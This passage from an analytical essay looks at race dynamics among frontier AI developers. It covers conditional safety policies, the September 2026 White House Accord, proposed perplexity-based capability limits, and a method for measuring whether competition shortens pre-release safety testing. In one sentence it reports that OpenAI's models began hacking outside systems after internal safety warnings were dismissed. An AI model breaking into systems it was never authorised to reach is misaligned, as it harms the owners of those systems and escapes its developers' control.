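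Google DeepMind took a related position in version 2 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from February 2025. It argued that its safety measures would protect society only if other developers took similar ones, and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did. Such a policy can support restraint if each company expects the others to keep to it, but it also lets all of them abandon their safety measures if each expects the others to do so.

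Anthropic's policy has come closest to the idea that a leader should use its lead to improve safety. *Time* reported in February 2026 that version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless adequate safety measures were ready. The company instead said it would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

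The new promise follows the model's logic and has the same weakness. In the model, a leader has almost nothing to spend on safety when its rivals are level. By the measurements of November 2026, Anthropic was barely ahead of OpenAI, if at all, so a promise that applies only to a clear leader might not apply. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it is leading and whether the risk is significant.

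The lead over China would not leave much time to slow down. Amodei's example of a leader that slows down for six months assumed a two-year lead. In Epoch's data the lead averages seven months, so the same delay would use up nearly all of it.

### Attempts to slow down together

If no company has enough of a lead to slow down alone, several could slow down together. Amodei called for this in September 2026. He wanted developers to pace the frontier, meaning to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. As Fudenberg and Koh recount, Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the profits of established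 companies.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page text calls for four layers of controls and audits, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. It mentions possible future laws but is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It sets no penalties or limit on speed, so the racing labs in Gan's model do not slow down in response.

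President Trump called the Accord morally binding, and his adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei called it only "a start". On the same day, Basu recounts, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Altman said that OpenAI would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay might ease investor pressure, but it does not commit the company to slower research.

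Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further on 30 November. According to *The Next Web*, they proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text:

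perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Better models have lower perplexity. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives each a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2.

The proposal resembles pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a leader waits at a safety threshold while its rival catches up. The companies would then be level at the limit, where many models predict the most intense competition, and they would compete on whatever the limit did not measure.

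In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Kaplan argued that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push companies toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards. Two models can predict text equally well even though one has had much more of this training and is far better at completing long tasks. A company could therefore obey the limit and still build a lead that its rivals and regulators did not see.

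Kaplan still published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to work with OpenAI on a better approach. The table separates promises and proposals from what had happened by the first week of December.

| Initiative | What it promised or proposed | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's call, September | Slower progress by all leading developers | Rival executives expressed support |
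| White House Accord, September | Safety controls, outside audits and board oversight | Six companies signed |
| Altman and Brockman, November | Shared limits on capability | OpenAI proposed a measure |
| Kaplan's reply, December | Cooperation on a better measure | Anthropic published its perplexity figures |

None of these steps limited how fast anyone could go. The pace of releases shows no sign of restraint either, since Anthropic set a new record on Epoch's index about two months after Amodei's call, with a score above the recent trend. This doesn't show that Amodei was insincere, because he asked for collective restraint, and in most models of the race a company that slows down alone falls behind and reduces the danger only a little.

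The published figures are a small step toward the transparency that Fudenberg and Koh recommend. They would be more useful for pacing if companies reported them for internal models at regular intervals and let outsiders check them.

### How to tell whether safety follows the gap

No public data yet show whether companies take more or less care as the gap between them changes. The most practical measure might be the number of days safety testers have with a finished model before its release, which governments could start collecting. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the US government agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 to test their models. Government evaluators could therefore record when each model arrives and when the company releases it.

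Let g be a company's lead in months, negative if it is behind, and |g| the size of the gap in either direction. Researchers could then estimate

days of testing = a + b·g + c·|g|

Testing time would change by b + c days for each extra month of lead, and by c − b days for each extra month a company falls behind. If close races are the least safe, both values should be positive. If capable laggards gamble, c − b should be negative, at least until they are too far behind to have a chance. If leaders are more willing to wait for a rival close behind, as Fudenberg and Koh predict, b + c should be negative.

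The number of days a company spends testing a model is an imperfect measure of safety, because automated tests can do more in less time. Researchers would also want to know how much computing power each company gives to safety research, what its safety staff recommended, and whether managers followed the advice. They would need the company's own estimate at the time of its gap with rivals, including unreleased models, because managers respond to the gap they believe exists.

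Surprise releases such as R1 and Kimi K3 would provide the best evidence of how companies respond to rivals. Before the surprise, a company has already planned its own release date and test schedule. If it then shortens the tests, and companies less exposed to the new rival do not, the rival is a likely cause. Companies could leave these plans with an independent auditor, who would publish them after the company releases its model.

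Even then, researchers would need many model releases to tell whether a close rival shortens testing. Suppose testing times typically vary by ten days for unrelated reasons, and a close rival shortens them by five days. Researchers would need about 63 releases with a close rival and 63 without one to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The leading companies would probably take several years to release that many major models.
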